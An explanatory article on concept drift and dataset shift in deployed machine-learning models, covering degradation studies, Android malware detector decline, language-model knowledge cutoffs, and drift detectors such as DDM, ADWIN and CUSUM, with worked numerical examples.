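# Concept drift, seasonal shift and outdated knowledge in deployed AI models

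## What does it mean for a model to fall out of date?

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples and applies to new cases. Banks use such models to flag fraudulent payments, and shops use them to forecast demand. The examples come from a particular period, and the model keeps making predictions after that period ends. If the world changes, the predictions can get worse even though nobody has changed the model. Researchers study this problem under the names "concept drift" and "dataset shift". A related problem affects language models, the programs behind chatbots, because their knowledge of the world ends at about the same date as their training text.

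An ice-cream wholesaler has to decide each evening how many crates to load for the next day. She has records from April to September of two years, showing each day's temperature and how many crates the town's kiosks ordered. Temperature is the input, x, and orders are the outcome, y. The true outcome recorded for a day is that day's label. A program fits a curve to these pairs, and the wholesaler then enters the next day's temperature to get a prediction of orders.

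### Three ways the data can change

Statisticians describe records like hers by a joint distribution, P(x,y), which gives how often each combination of temperature and orders occurs. The model learns from the joint distribution of one period and the wholesaler uses it in another. Nothing guarantees that the two are the same. When they differ, it helps to know which part differs, and the joint distribution splits into parts in two ways:

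P(x,y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

Here P(x) is how often each temperature occurs, and P(y|x), read "y given x", is how likely each order size is at a given temperature. The model is meant to estimate P(y|x). In the other split, P(y) is how common each order size is, and P(x|y) is how likely each temperature is on days with orders of a given size.

Suppose days are either hot or cool, and orders are either large or small. In the records, 40% of days are hot. Large orders come on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool days, so they come on 44% of all days.

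Then, one June, 80% of days are hot. This is covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs, P(x), while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Large orders now come on 68% of days because more days are hot, though the wholesaler may well think that something has happened to her trade. A hot day still brings a large order four times in five, as the model predicts.

Now suppose that the weather is ordinary but a competitor opens across town, and large orders come on only 50% of hot days. The relation P(y|x) has changed, which is called concept drift. The model still puts the chance at 80%, which is now wrong. Temperature readings alone can't reveal the problem, because P(x) has not changed.

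Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(y), while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. It fits ice-cream orders badly, because the weather causes the orders and not the other way round. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, confined label shift (their "prior probability shift") to problems where the outcome causes the inputs, such as medical diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms. The wholesaler has a problem of this sort too. She lends freezers to the kiosks and wants to tell from a temperature reading whether a freezer is faulty. Bayes' rule, which follows from setting the two splits equal, gives the answer:

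P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y) / P(x)

Suppose 10% of freezers are faulty, and 90% of faulty freezers and 10% of sound ones give a warm reading. Out of 100 freezers, 9 faulty ones and 9 sound ones will read warm, so a freezer that reads warm has a 50% chance of being faulty. If an ageing batch raises the share of faulty freezers to 30%, 27 faulty ones and 7 sound ones will read warm, and the same reading means a 79% chance of a fault.

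Label shift has therefore changed P(y|x), so strictly it is also concept drift. The separate name is still useful because label shift is easier to correct. If P(x|y) is unchanged, putting the new P(y) into Bayes' rule corrects the prediction, without retraining the model to recognise a faulty freezer.

But a change in P(y) alone does not establish label shift. In the hot June, the share of days with large orders rose from 44% to 68%, and the share of those large-order days that were hot also rose, from 73% in the records to 94%. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, pointed out that P(y) cannot change unless P(x) or P(y|x) does. A wholesaler who tracks only her total sales cannot tell which one changed. Webb and colleagues also doubted the value of sorting problems by causal direction, because in many real tasks some inputs cause the outcome and others result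 from it, and many learning programs use only the correlation anyway.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both parts of a split change at once, because they considered these cases rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. It is doubtful that they are rarer, because one change can make the other more likely. For example, competitors open in hot summers and probably prefer to, so a change in the weather can coincide with a change in the competition.

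### Real and virtual drift

Many of these terms have alternatives. The most common are "real drift", for a change in P(y|x), and "virtual drift", for a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) the same. Many authors also use "concept drift" broadly, for any change in P(x,y), which makes real and virtual drift both kinds of concept drift. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) used both the narrow and broad senses in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*. Their summary ties concept drift to a changing relation between input and target, while their formal definition includes any change in the joint distribution. They also found that authors disagree about "virtual drift". Some use it for a change that moves the boundary at which a classifier switches from one answer to another, and others for a change that leaves the target concept the same.

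| Term | What changes | What stays the same | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | virtual drift, data drift, sampling shift, population drift |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | prior probability shift, shifting priors |
| Concept drift, narrow sense | P(y given x) | P(x) may or may not | real drift, concept shift, class drift, population drift |
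| Concept drift, broad sense | any part of P(x,y) | nothing in particular | dataset shift |

"Population drift" appears twice in the table because sources use it differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list it as an equivalent of covariate shift, while *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists it among the names for a change in P(y|x). The narrow sense of "concept drift" is more useful to anyone who runs a model because it identifies only the cases in which the relation between inputs and outputs has changed.

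### Wrong, or in unfamiliar conditions?

Calling the hot June harmless assumes that the model was already right about hot days. Suppose the program fitted a straight line to days between 12 and 26 degrees, but orders actually level off above 30 because the kiosks run out of freezer space. At 34 degrees the line predicts far too many crates. The relation between temperature and orders has not changed, since the kiosks' freezers were the same size last year. The model was always wrong about such hot days, and nobody noticed because there were hardly any.

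Covariate shift can thus raise a model's error while P(y|x) stays fixed, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also notes. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of covariate shift. In "zoom-in" drift, the new cases are concentrated in a region where the old data was sparse, and in "expansionary" drift, they fall where there was no old data. If the records held a few 27-degree days but none at 34 degrees, a June of 27-degree days would be zoom-in drift and a June of 34-degree days would be expansionary drift.

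The example Moreno-Torres and colleagues used to illustrate the harm of covariate shift does not fit their own definition, which requires P(y|x) to stay fixed. They started with two classes, each spread in a bell curve around its own centre, at −1.5 and 1.5, then moved the second centre to 0.5. This shifts the best dividing line and leaves the old classifier with a worse one, but it also changes P(y|x) for the points in between. When P(y|x) is fixed, the ideal line stays where it is, though the error rate of an imperfect line can change.

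According to *What Changed?* (2026), real drift calls for retraining, which means fitting a new version of the model on more recent data, while virtual drift calls for reweighting the existing data or collecting more. The paper adds that retraining in response to virtual drift wastes labels and can degrade calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The advice on virtual drift is good for a wholesaler with some hot days in her records, because she can count those days more heavily. If she has none, she has to wait for hot days and fit the curve again, which in practice looks much like retraining.

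Winter is harder to classify. It is a seasonal shift, a change in the data that recurs every year. The records stop in September, so a freezing day is a new input, and to that extent winter is covariate shift. But a 14-degree day in December is not new, because the records include many 14-degree days from April, when the kiosks had just opened and families were out. In December half the kiosks are shut, and the same temperature brings far fewer orders. If temperature is the only input, P(y|x) has changed and the model is wrong. Adding the month as an input removes the drift, because the relation between month, temperature and orders is much the same every year, but the records still contain no December data.

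So whether winter counts as concept drift depends on what the wholesaler chose to record. Widmer and Kubat (1996) called such an unrecorded influence a "hidden context" in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. Their examples included weather-prediction rules that vary with the season.

A hidden cause can also make it look as if an effect has changed when it hasn't. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that doctors give mostly to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If severe illness becomes more common, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works exactly as before. If nobody has recorded severity, nobody can tell from observational data alone that the treatment's effect is unchanged. Barboza and colleagues reserve the term "structural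 drift" for the arrival or loss of a cause, as when a new tax begins to affect demand that used to depend on price alone. The wholesaler's competitor is another example of structural drift.

### How a change unfolds over time

If the largest chain of kiosks signs with the competitor on 1 July, the drift is abrupt, because a new relation replaces the old one overnight. In incremental drift, the relation changes smoothly through intermediate stages, as when customers come to prefer frozen yogurt a little more each year. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines gradual drift as a period in which the old and new relations both operate, and the odds of a case coming from one or the other change. Kiosks that try the competitor one week, come back the next and leave for good in August would produce this pattern. In recurring drift, an earlier relation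 returns. Hinder and colleagues give seasonality as a cause, and a rival ice-cream van that appears only in the school holidays would be another.

Webb and colleagues plotted a set of curves to show that older definitions of these patterns were too loose to determine which curves were gradual. They proposed measuring drift instead. Its magnitude is the distance between the situation at its start and at its end, its duration is the time between them, and its path length is the total movement along the way. If the chance of a large order on a hot day falls steadily from 80% to 50%, magnitude and path length are both 30 points. If it drops to 50%, recovers to 80% and drops to 50% again, the magnitude is still 30 points but the path length is 90, and the wholesaler will have found the summer much harder to plan for.

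A one-off anomaly is not drift. If a brass-band festival empties every freezer in town on a single Saturday, Gama and colleagues would leave the model as it is, and they are right to, since a model that adjusted to the festival would overstock the following Saturday. But on the day itself, an anomaly and the first day of a lasting change can look identical. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) makes this point about gradual drift, whose first few cases are easily mistaken for random noise. More cases will show which it is, but in the meantime the wholesaler will have spoiled or missing crates.

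### From the fox to the feedback loop

Research on the subject started from this dilemma. *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) describes a fox that must revise its model of prey because the rabbit's coat is brown in summer but not in winter, and signs of rain that stop working after a volcanic eruption. When a prediction fails, the learner has to work out whether the failure is noise or the beginning of drift. Schlimmer and Granger's program, STAGGER, stored simple descriptions such as "low barometer", each with one weight for how much its presence raised the expectation of rain and another for how much its absence lowered it. The program adjusted the weights after every labelled example, so a sign that stopped working gradually lost its influence.

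Widmer and Kubat added deliberate forgetting. Their FLORA programs learned only from a window of recent examples, and from the second version on, they shrank the window when a fall in accuracy suggested drift. FLORA3 also stored old sets of rules to reuse if an earlier context returned, but it dropped a rule as soon as one example contradicted it. FLORA4 waited for statistical evidence against a rule, so it reacted more slowly to a change but returned to high accuracy sooner. Its advantage grew when Widmer and Kubat assigned a fifth of the training labels at random. They also noted that the four seasons follow a cycle and that a learner should be able to predict which context comes next, but they left this for later work.

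Gama and colleagues organized the scattered methods around a three-step loop. First, the model makes a prediction. When the true label arrives later, the program calculates the error, and it can then use the case to update the model. Drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a stream of data or errors appears to have changed, belong to the second step.

### The knowledge cutoff

A language model learns from a large body of text, and its knowledge cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. If, a year after the competitor opened, someone asks the model who supplies ice cream to the town's kiosks, it may name only the wholesaler unless it looks the answer up. This is called a stale answer because it was once true and the model gives it as if it still were. In the notation of drift, x is the identical question but the right y has changed, so the case resembles concept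 drift more than covariate shift. The question is ordinary, and nothing in it shows that the answer is out of date.

The resemblance does not extend to feedback. The wholesaler knows by the next evening how many crates the kiosks took, so every prediction gets a label. In ordinary use, a language model's answer goes to a user, and usually no record of the right answer comes back, so a detector that depends on errors cannot work. Predictive models sometimes have the same problem. Gama and colleagues acknowledge that labels can come late or not at all. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

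Unlike the wholesaler's model, which was trained on two summers, a language model is trained on a mix of pages from many years, including old statements and newer ones that contradict them. As a result, the model's effective cutoff on a subject, the date up to which its knowledge is current, can differ from the cutoff its developer states.

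## How much accuracy do deployed models lose over time?

The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half of a model's score, depending on the task, the time elapsed and the measure. Most of the evidence comes from replays, in which researchers simulate deployment by training a model on old records and testing it on newer ones. Replays are easy to run, and the researchers already have every label. But they leave out how people would have acted on the predictions, such as by treating a patient early because the model flagged her.

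Failures of deployed models are harder to quantify, but one is well known. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi et al., 2022) describes a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. It performed remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the actual incidence in 2013.

*Wild-Time* is a collection of five datasets for replays, covering six tasks. For each task, Yao and colleagues trained a model on the earlier years, then tested it on held-out cases from those years and on cases from later years. As a check, they also trained a model on data from all periods and tested it on the later cases.

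| Task | Score in training period | Score in later years | Score in later years after training on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a school portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| News category from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
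| Research field from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the row for death in hospital, which gives the AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

The average drop in the table is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores, while the abstract of *Wild-Time* gives 20%. One passage mentions seven datasets instead of five, so the 20% may be left over from an earlier version. Neither number estimates a typical model's loss, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. An average over years can also hide a very bad year. The portrait model was right 79.5% of the time after 1970 but only 63% of the time in its worst year, on a task where random guessing is right about half the time.

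The hospital results are the most worrying. They come from American admissions, with training data from 2008 to 2013 and test data from the following years. The inputs are standard codes for diagnoses and treatments, and American hospitals switched to a new edition of the diagnosis codes in October 2015, in the middle of the test period. Some of the 18-point loss in predicting deaths may therefore reflect the change in coding rather than changes in medical care, though a hospital using the model would have been affected either way.

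Yao and colleagues tried 13 training methods, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. Newer methods have done better on some of the same data. In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) weighted past periods by their relevance. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) extrapolated how a model's parameters change.

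### An outdated model or harder cases?

A lower score on later cases doesn't prove a model is out of date, because the later cases may be harder. Suppose the ice-cream wholesaler only wants to know whether tomorrow's order will be large or small. Her model is right on 90% of clearly hot or cold days and on 60% of mild days, when the order could be either size. In her records, 80% of days are clearly hot or cold, so the model is right on 84% of all days (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%).

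One year the weather is mild, and only 40% of days are clearly hot or cold. Accuracy falls to 72%. The relation between temperature and orders hasn't changed, so a retrained model would do no better. The next year the weather is back to normal, but a competitor opens and the model is right on only 75% of the hot and cold days. Accuracy is again 72%, but this time retraining would help, and would bring it back to 84% if the new pattern is as regular as the old one.

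The average can even stay the same despite the loss. If the competitor's arrival cuts accuracy on hot and cold days to 84%, and the month has no mild days, the wholesaler will see the same 84% as before.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that researchers often mistake harder data for a failure to adapt. They propose comparing the old model with an "oracle", a model trained on data from the period of the test:

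g(t,τ) = A(t,τ) / A(τ,τ)

Here A(t,τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. The ratio g is 72/72, or 1, in the wholesaler's mild year and 72/84, or 0.86, after the competitor opens. Iovine and colleagues also divide the old model's average accuracy over several later periods by the oracle's, and call the result the Temporal Adaptation Score.

Their main example is the set of school portraits. Around 1970, one model's accuracy was about 99% on photographs from the training period and 77% on later ones, which was still about 90% of the oracle's accuracy. That puts the oracle at roughly 86%. By this estimate, about 13 of the 22 lost points are due to harder photographs and 9 to the model's age. Iovine and colleagues suggest that portraits of boys and girls came to look more alike.

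The correction is useful, but the score overstates how well old models perform. Random guessing would get half the portraits right and so would score 58% against an oracle with 86% accuracy. Counting only accuracy above 50%, the old model kept about three quarters of the oracle's advantage over chance, not 90%. An oracle can also do badly because it has too few training examples, which makes the data look harder than it is. The model that Yao and colleagues trained on all periods got 94.6% of the later portraits right, so most of them can't be very hard. But it got only 78.6% right in its worst year, so Iovine and colleagues may well be right about particular years.

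The last column of the table allows the same comparison for the other tasks. Training on all periods recovered the whole loss in predicting deaths, and more than three quarters of it for satellite images, headlines and research papers, so those models had lost accuracy mostly because they were out of date. For readmission, however, the model trained on all periods did even worse than the old one. Yao and colleagues concluded that harder cases do not explain the drop on any task, but their readmission figures don't support this.

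Cases can become harder to predict through concept drift as well as covariate shift. If the kiosks start to order erratically, P(y|x) has changed, but retraining won't restore the old accuracy. Whether a new model would do better matters more to the wholesaler than what the change is called.

Iovine and colleagues also tried to measure how long a model stays reliable. On satellite images, a model that they updated year by year lasted an average of 5.1 years after its last update, but they counted it as reliable if it kept 60% of the oracle's accuracy, which is a generous standard. They also found that clear evidence of drift took about six years to appear for most models. They read this as a common limit, but it mostly reflects how far they looked. They looked only six years ahead and entered a 7 whenever they found no clear drift. In the one series they published year by year, eight of the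 ten entries are 7s.

### Do some kinds of model last longer?

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared types of neural network on portraits, Amazon reviews and research papers. They trained each network on all data up to a given date, tested it on every later period, and repeated this for successive dates.

On portraits, the larger convolutional networks, which search an image for small local patterns, scored about 93% on their training period and 79% on later years. A small network with no built-in assumptions about the layout of images fell only from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti mapped which pixels most influenced the answers. These were concentrated around the eyes in the convolutional network and spread over the whole picture in the plain network. They argue that the most useful clues in a given period also become outdated fastest.

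They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust, and that the choice of model should depend on how long it has to last between retrainings. This is reasonable, but the model that loses the most accuracy doesn't necessarily end up the worst. The convolutional networks lost twice as many points as the small plain network but were still about 17 points ahead of it on later years. Their lead disappeared only in the most distant years, when every network performed close to chance. Size may also explain some of the pattern, since the smallest versions of several networks lost less than the larger ones.

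Frozen pretrained encoders were steadier than the convolutional networks, losing 8 to 10 points on portraits. These encoders had already been trained on a large general collection, and Holzinger and Colletti left them unchanged and fitted only a small final part to the task. But an encoder that was steady on one task could be less steady on another. DeBERTa-v3, one of the encoders, had the smallest rise in error of any model on Amazon reviews but lost 6.5 points of AUC on research papers, where most models lost about 3.

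The encoders were also trained on recent general material, so an encoder standing in for a model of 1970 has probably already processed pictures with the hairstyles of 1990. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge a similar problem with research papers, where the text encoder had learned the vocabulary in advance. A real model of 1970 could not have been trained on later material, so the replay probably overstates how well it would have kept its accuracy.

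### The claim that 91% of models degrade

The most repeated figure on this subject is that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs.

These were replays too. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, the program trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days later. Vela and colleagues then divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

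relative error = MSE(later) / MSE(at training)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A ratio of 1 means the error has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

The 32 datasets cover only four subjects: flight delays at 15 American airports, 11 share prices, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. Every task was to predict a number, so the figure does not cover fraud detectors, image classifiers or language models.

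Vela and colleagues also gave no explicit rule for when a pair counted as degraded. In a separate analysis they called a model accurate as long as its error stayed below twice the original, but they did not tie the 91% to that threshold. The effect of a doubled error depends on how accurate the model was at first. The models initially explained between 70% and 90% of the variation in outcomes. If that variation stays the same, doubling the error takes a model from 90% to 80%, which many users could accept, or from 70% to 40%, which would probably be too low for them.

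The study also has no oracle, so it cannot separate the effect of an outdated model from that of a period that is harder to predict. Squared error also depends on the scale of the data. If a share price doubles and the model's percentage errors stay the same, the MSE quadruples unless someone rescales the prices. Vela and colleagues argue that random starting dates minimize the influence of long-term changes in the data. But the test always comes after the training, so a steady trend will shift the ratio in the same direction from every starting date.

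Their boldest conclusion is that degradation is a separate phenomenon from drift. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. This shows that the amount of change in the data isn't enough to predict how a given model will perform, but not that a model can degrade while the data stays the same. If P(x,y) were constant, a fixed model's expected error would be constant too. The data probably shifted slightly, into a region where the network predicted poorly and the linear model didn't.

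The study by Vela and colleagues shows that ordinary forecasting models often get worse if nobody updates them, even on data without abrupt changes. The researchers deliberately excluded data with such changes. They did not survey AI systems in use, so it is a mistake to quote the 91% as if they had.

### Malware, where opponents cause drift

Malware developers deliberately try to make detection models fail. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoumniBot, Android malware that scrambles the file describing its components and permissions to evade analysis.

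For years, published scores gave little sign of trouble. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) traced much of this success to random splits between training and test data. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split puts some members of almost every family into the training data, including families that would not yet have existed when a real detector went into service. During testing, the detector then only has to recognize other members of families it was trained on.

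Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two well-known detectors. With the apps split randomly between training and testing, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

Even when detectors are tested on apps newer than their training data, their scores can be misleading if the share of malware is unrealistic. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised that share to 90% in both training and test data, the same detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 on the later apps. Flagging every app as malware would score 0.95 on such a test.

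Haque and colleagues extended the time span with a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four types of detector on 2013 and 2014, keeping back the last month of each year for a first test. The best of them on that test, a decision-tree program called LightGBM, produced these results:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
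| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

In the last period, the detector missed nearly two thirds of the malware but flagged fewer harmless apps than before, so users would have had less reason to notice that it was failing. F1 declined unevenly, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering from 2019 to 2022 and dropping again after 2023.

Some of that movement may come from F1 itself, which depends on the mix of malicious and harmless apps. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of each but found little malware for 2017 and for 2023 onwards. With the error rates in the last row, F1 would be 0.52 if half the apps were malware and 0.45 if one in twenty were. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on the mix, so it is the better measure here.

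In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained malware detectors only on apps from 2013. The F1 score of a LightGBM detector that used features read from an app's code fell from 0.92 in 2014 to 0.36 in 2018–2025, but its AUC fell only from 98% to 84%. AUC depends on how the detector ranks apps by suspicion, while F1 also depends on the cutoff above which it flags them. The detector therefore still ranked apps fairly well, and a lower cutoff would have caught more malware but also flagged more harmless apps.

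Attackers cause only part of this drift. Kamol and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *LAMDA*, found that the features of harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 state than those of malware, probably because Android and its developers' tools had changed. This contradicts Haque and colleagues, who supposed that few harmless apps were flagged because harmless apps change less. A likelier explanation for the low rate is that the detectors flag apps that resemble old malware and pass unfamiliar ones.

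The loss can be mild over shorter periods. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested EMBER, an established malware detector, on programs that appeared between June 2023 and December 2024. F1 fell from 0.948 on the earliest quarter of the programs to 0.905 on the latest quarter.

Updating the detector helps, but it does not stop the decline. Kamol and colleagues tried a method that retrains every month on up to 400 newly labelled apps, and its score with code features still fell from 96% in 2014 to 71% in 2018–2025. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' work, also found that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

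## How can drift be detected when the true outcomes are known?

Retraining takes time and labels, so operators need to know when it is worth doing. The most direct evidence is the model's errors. As labels arrive, a program records 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, and a drift detector looks for a rise in the error rate that is too large to be chance.

A model's errors can reveal changes that its inputs don't, such as the arrival of the ice-cream wholesaler's competitor. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* points out that error-based detectors react only to changes that hurt the predictions. But these detectors depend on labels arriving quickly.

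A detector can raise a false alarm when nothing relevant has changed, or it can detect a real change late or miss it entirely. The detection delay is the number of cases between a change and the first correct alarm. Making a detector more sensitive shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

Suppose the wholesaler's model now predicts whether each of 20 kiosks will place a large or a small order the next day. That gives her 20 labelled cases a day.

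### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. DDM keeps the model's error rate p over all n cases so far, along with its standard deviation:

s = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

This is roughly how far p would stray from the true error rate by chance. DDM also stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. After each case it applies two rules:

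- Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- Drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

When DDM gives a warning, the program starts storing new cases. If p + s reaches the drift limit, the program discards the old model and trains a new one on the stored cases. If the error rate falls back before then, the program treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

Suppose the wholesaler's model has made 10% errors over 400 cases, or 20 days. Then s is 0.015, the warning limit is 0.13 and the drift limit is 0.145. The competitor then opens and the error rate doubles to 20%. If errors arrive exactly at that rate, p + s crosses the warning limit after about 73 more cases and the drift limit after about 180, or nine days. The new model is first trained on the roughly 100 cases between the two crossings.

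If the same change comes after 10,000 stable cases, DDM takes much longer to detect it. The drift limit is lower, at 0.109, because s has shrunk to 0.003, but p is an average over the whole history, so new errors raise it slowly. Crossing the limit takes about 640 cases, or 32 days. The delay grows roughly with the square root of the stable period, so after a million stable cases it would be about 6,000 cases.

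DDM can also declare drift too soon. Software usually waits for 30 cases before applying the rules. If the model gets all 30 right, p_min and s_min are both zero, and a single error is enough to declare drift. A model with a 1% error rate has a 74% chance of starting with 30 correct answers, compared with 4% for a model with a 10% error rate. The formula for s also assumes that errors are independent. A surprise thunderstorm can make the model wrong about most of the 20 kiosks at once, so the wholesaler's error rate will vary more than s allows for.

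Gama and colleagues tested the Drift Detection Method (DDM) on eight artificial streams. On a stream where the correct answers reverse, a decision tree had a final error rate of 49% without DDM and 8% with it. The error rate of a perceptron, a simple linear model, fell only from 12.6% to 11.5%, probably because it adjusts after every case even without DDM.

They also used half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market to predict whether prices were above or below their recent average. On the final day, a decision tree trained on all earlier data made 18.7% errors, one trained on the last year made 12.5%, and one trained on the data DDM had selected made 10.4%. A day has only 48 half-hours, so the trees made just nine, six and five errors. The final week is better evidence, because it has 336 half-hours. Training on DDM's selection led to 67 errors that week, compared with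 79 when training on all the data.

### Why ADWIN drops old data

DDM reacts slowly after a long stable period because it averages errors over all the cases so far. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, recommended error estimates that discount old cases. The simplest way is to use only the last few hundred cases, but the best number depends on when the next change will come. Using fewer cases makes the estimate respond faster to change but noisier in stable periods.

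ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", sets the length from the data. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. The window grows as long as the error rate seems constant. As new cases arrive, ADWIN tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n0 cases and a newer part with n1. The older part serves as the reference window, the past data with which a detector compares current data. ADWIN raises an alarm if the error rates of the two parts differ by at least

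ε = sqrt(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n = n0 + n1 and 1/m = 1/n0 + 1/n1

It then drops the oldest cases until no split fails the test. The number m depends mostly on the size of the smaller part, so a handful of new cases can't trigger an alarm unless the difference is very large. The setting δ, usually 0.002, limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. Over 10,000 steps, this limit would allow 20 false alarms, but the bound is cautious, so the real number is normally much lower.

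With 10,000 old cases at 10% errors, this formula needs about 920 new cases at 20% to detect the change, which is more than DDM needs. It needs so many because it has to hold even for data that vary far more than a model's errors do. Working versions of ADWIN therefore use a tighter limit based on the measured variance, which needs a little under 300 new cases. After a million old cases, they still need a little under 300, while DDM needs 6,000. ADWIN compares the new cases with the old ones instead of averaging them together, so a longer history only makes the old error rate more certain.

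With only 400 old cases, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% never quite reaches ADWIN's limit if errors arrive exactly at the expected rate, because 400 cases are too few to establish the old rate firmly enough. DDM requires less evidence, so it raises the alarm after 180 new cases.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on industrial inspection. It keeps a running score g that starts at zero and changes with each case:

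g(new) = max(0, g(old) + e − k)

Here e is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and k is the error rate the user will tolerate. CUSUM raises an alarm when g exceeds a limit h. If the wholesaler sets k to 0.15 and the model gets 10% of cases wrong, g tends to fall by 0.05 per case and so stays near zero. If the error rate rises to 20%, g grows by an average of 0.05 per case, so with h at 10 the alarm comes after about 200 cases. The length of the stable period beforehand doesn't affect this delay, because g can't fall below zero however many correct predictions the model makes.

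The trade-off between delay and false alarms is easy to calculate from the limit h. If the wholesaler halves h to 5, the delay falls from ten days to five, but false alarms become about 80 times as frequent. For her, that means about one false alarm a season instead of almost none, so the lower limit is probably better. A hospital that has to revalidate a model after every alarm might prefer the higher limit.

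The user must know the normal error rate to set k. The Page-Hinkley test replaces k with the average error so far plus a small margin. It adds up the differences between each new error and this value, and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest point.

### When more errors don't mean a worse model

All these methods track the overall error rate, which can rise under label shift. Suppose the wholesaler's freezer model misses 30% of faulty freezers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 10% of freezers are faulty, it misclassifies 7.5% of all freezers. If an ageing batch raises the share of faulty freezers to 30%, it misclassifies 12.5%, even though its error rates on faulty and sound freezers have not changed.

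*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) counts an alarm in this situation as false. It proposes tracking recall (here, the share of faulty freezers that the model flags) separately from specificity (the share of sound freezers that it passes). On artificial streams and four real datasets, a detector that tracked these rates raised no excess false alarms under label shift, while detectors based on the overall error rate did.

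Calling such alarms false is a little harsh, because the wholesaler really is getting more wrong answers. She can reduce them by putting the new share of faulty freezers into Bayes' rule. The alarm would mislead her only if she took it as a reason to retrain the model from scratch. She could tell which response is right by tracking both rates.

### Which detector works best?

Drift detection depends partly on the model whose errors the detector monitors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) showed this in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* using three detectors and three learners on one artificial stream with gradual drift. The learners were Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent pieces of evidence; a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive; and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which also replaces branches that stop predicting well.

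| Learner | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Detection delay in cases | Drifts missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% | 10.4 |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% | 14.2 |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% | 8.8 |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% | 40.4 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% | 1.1 |
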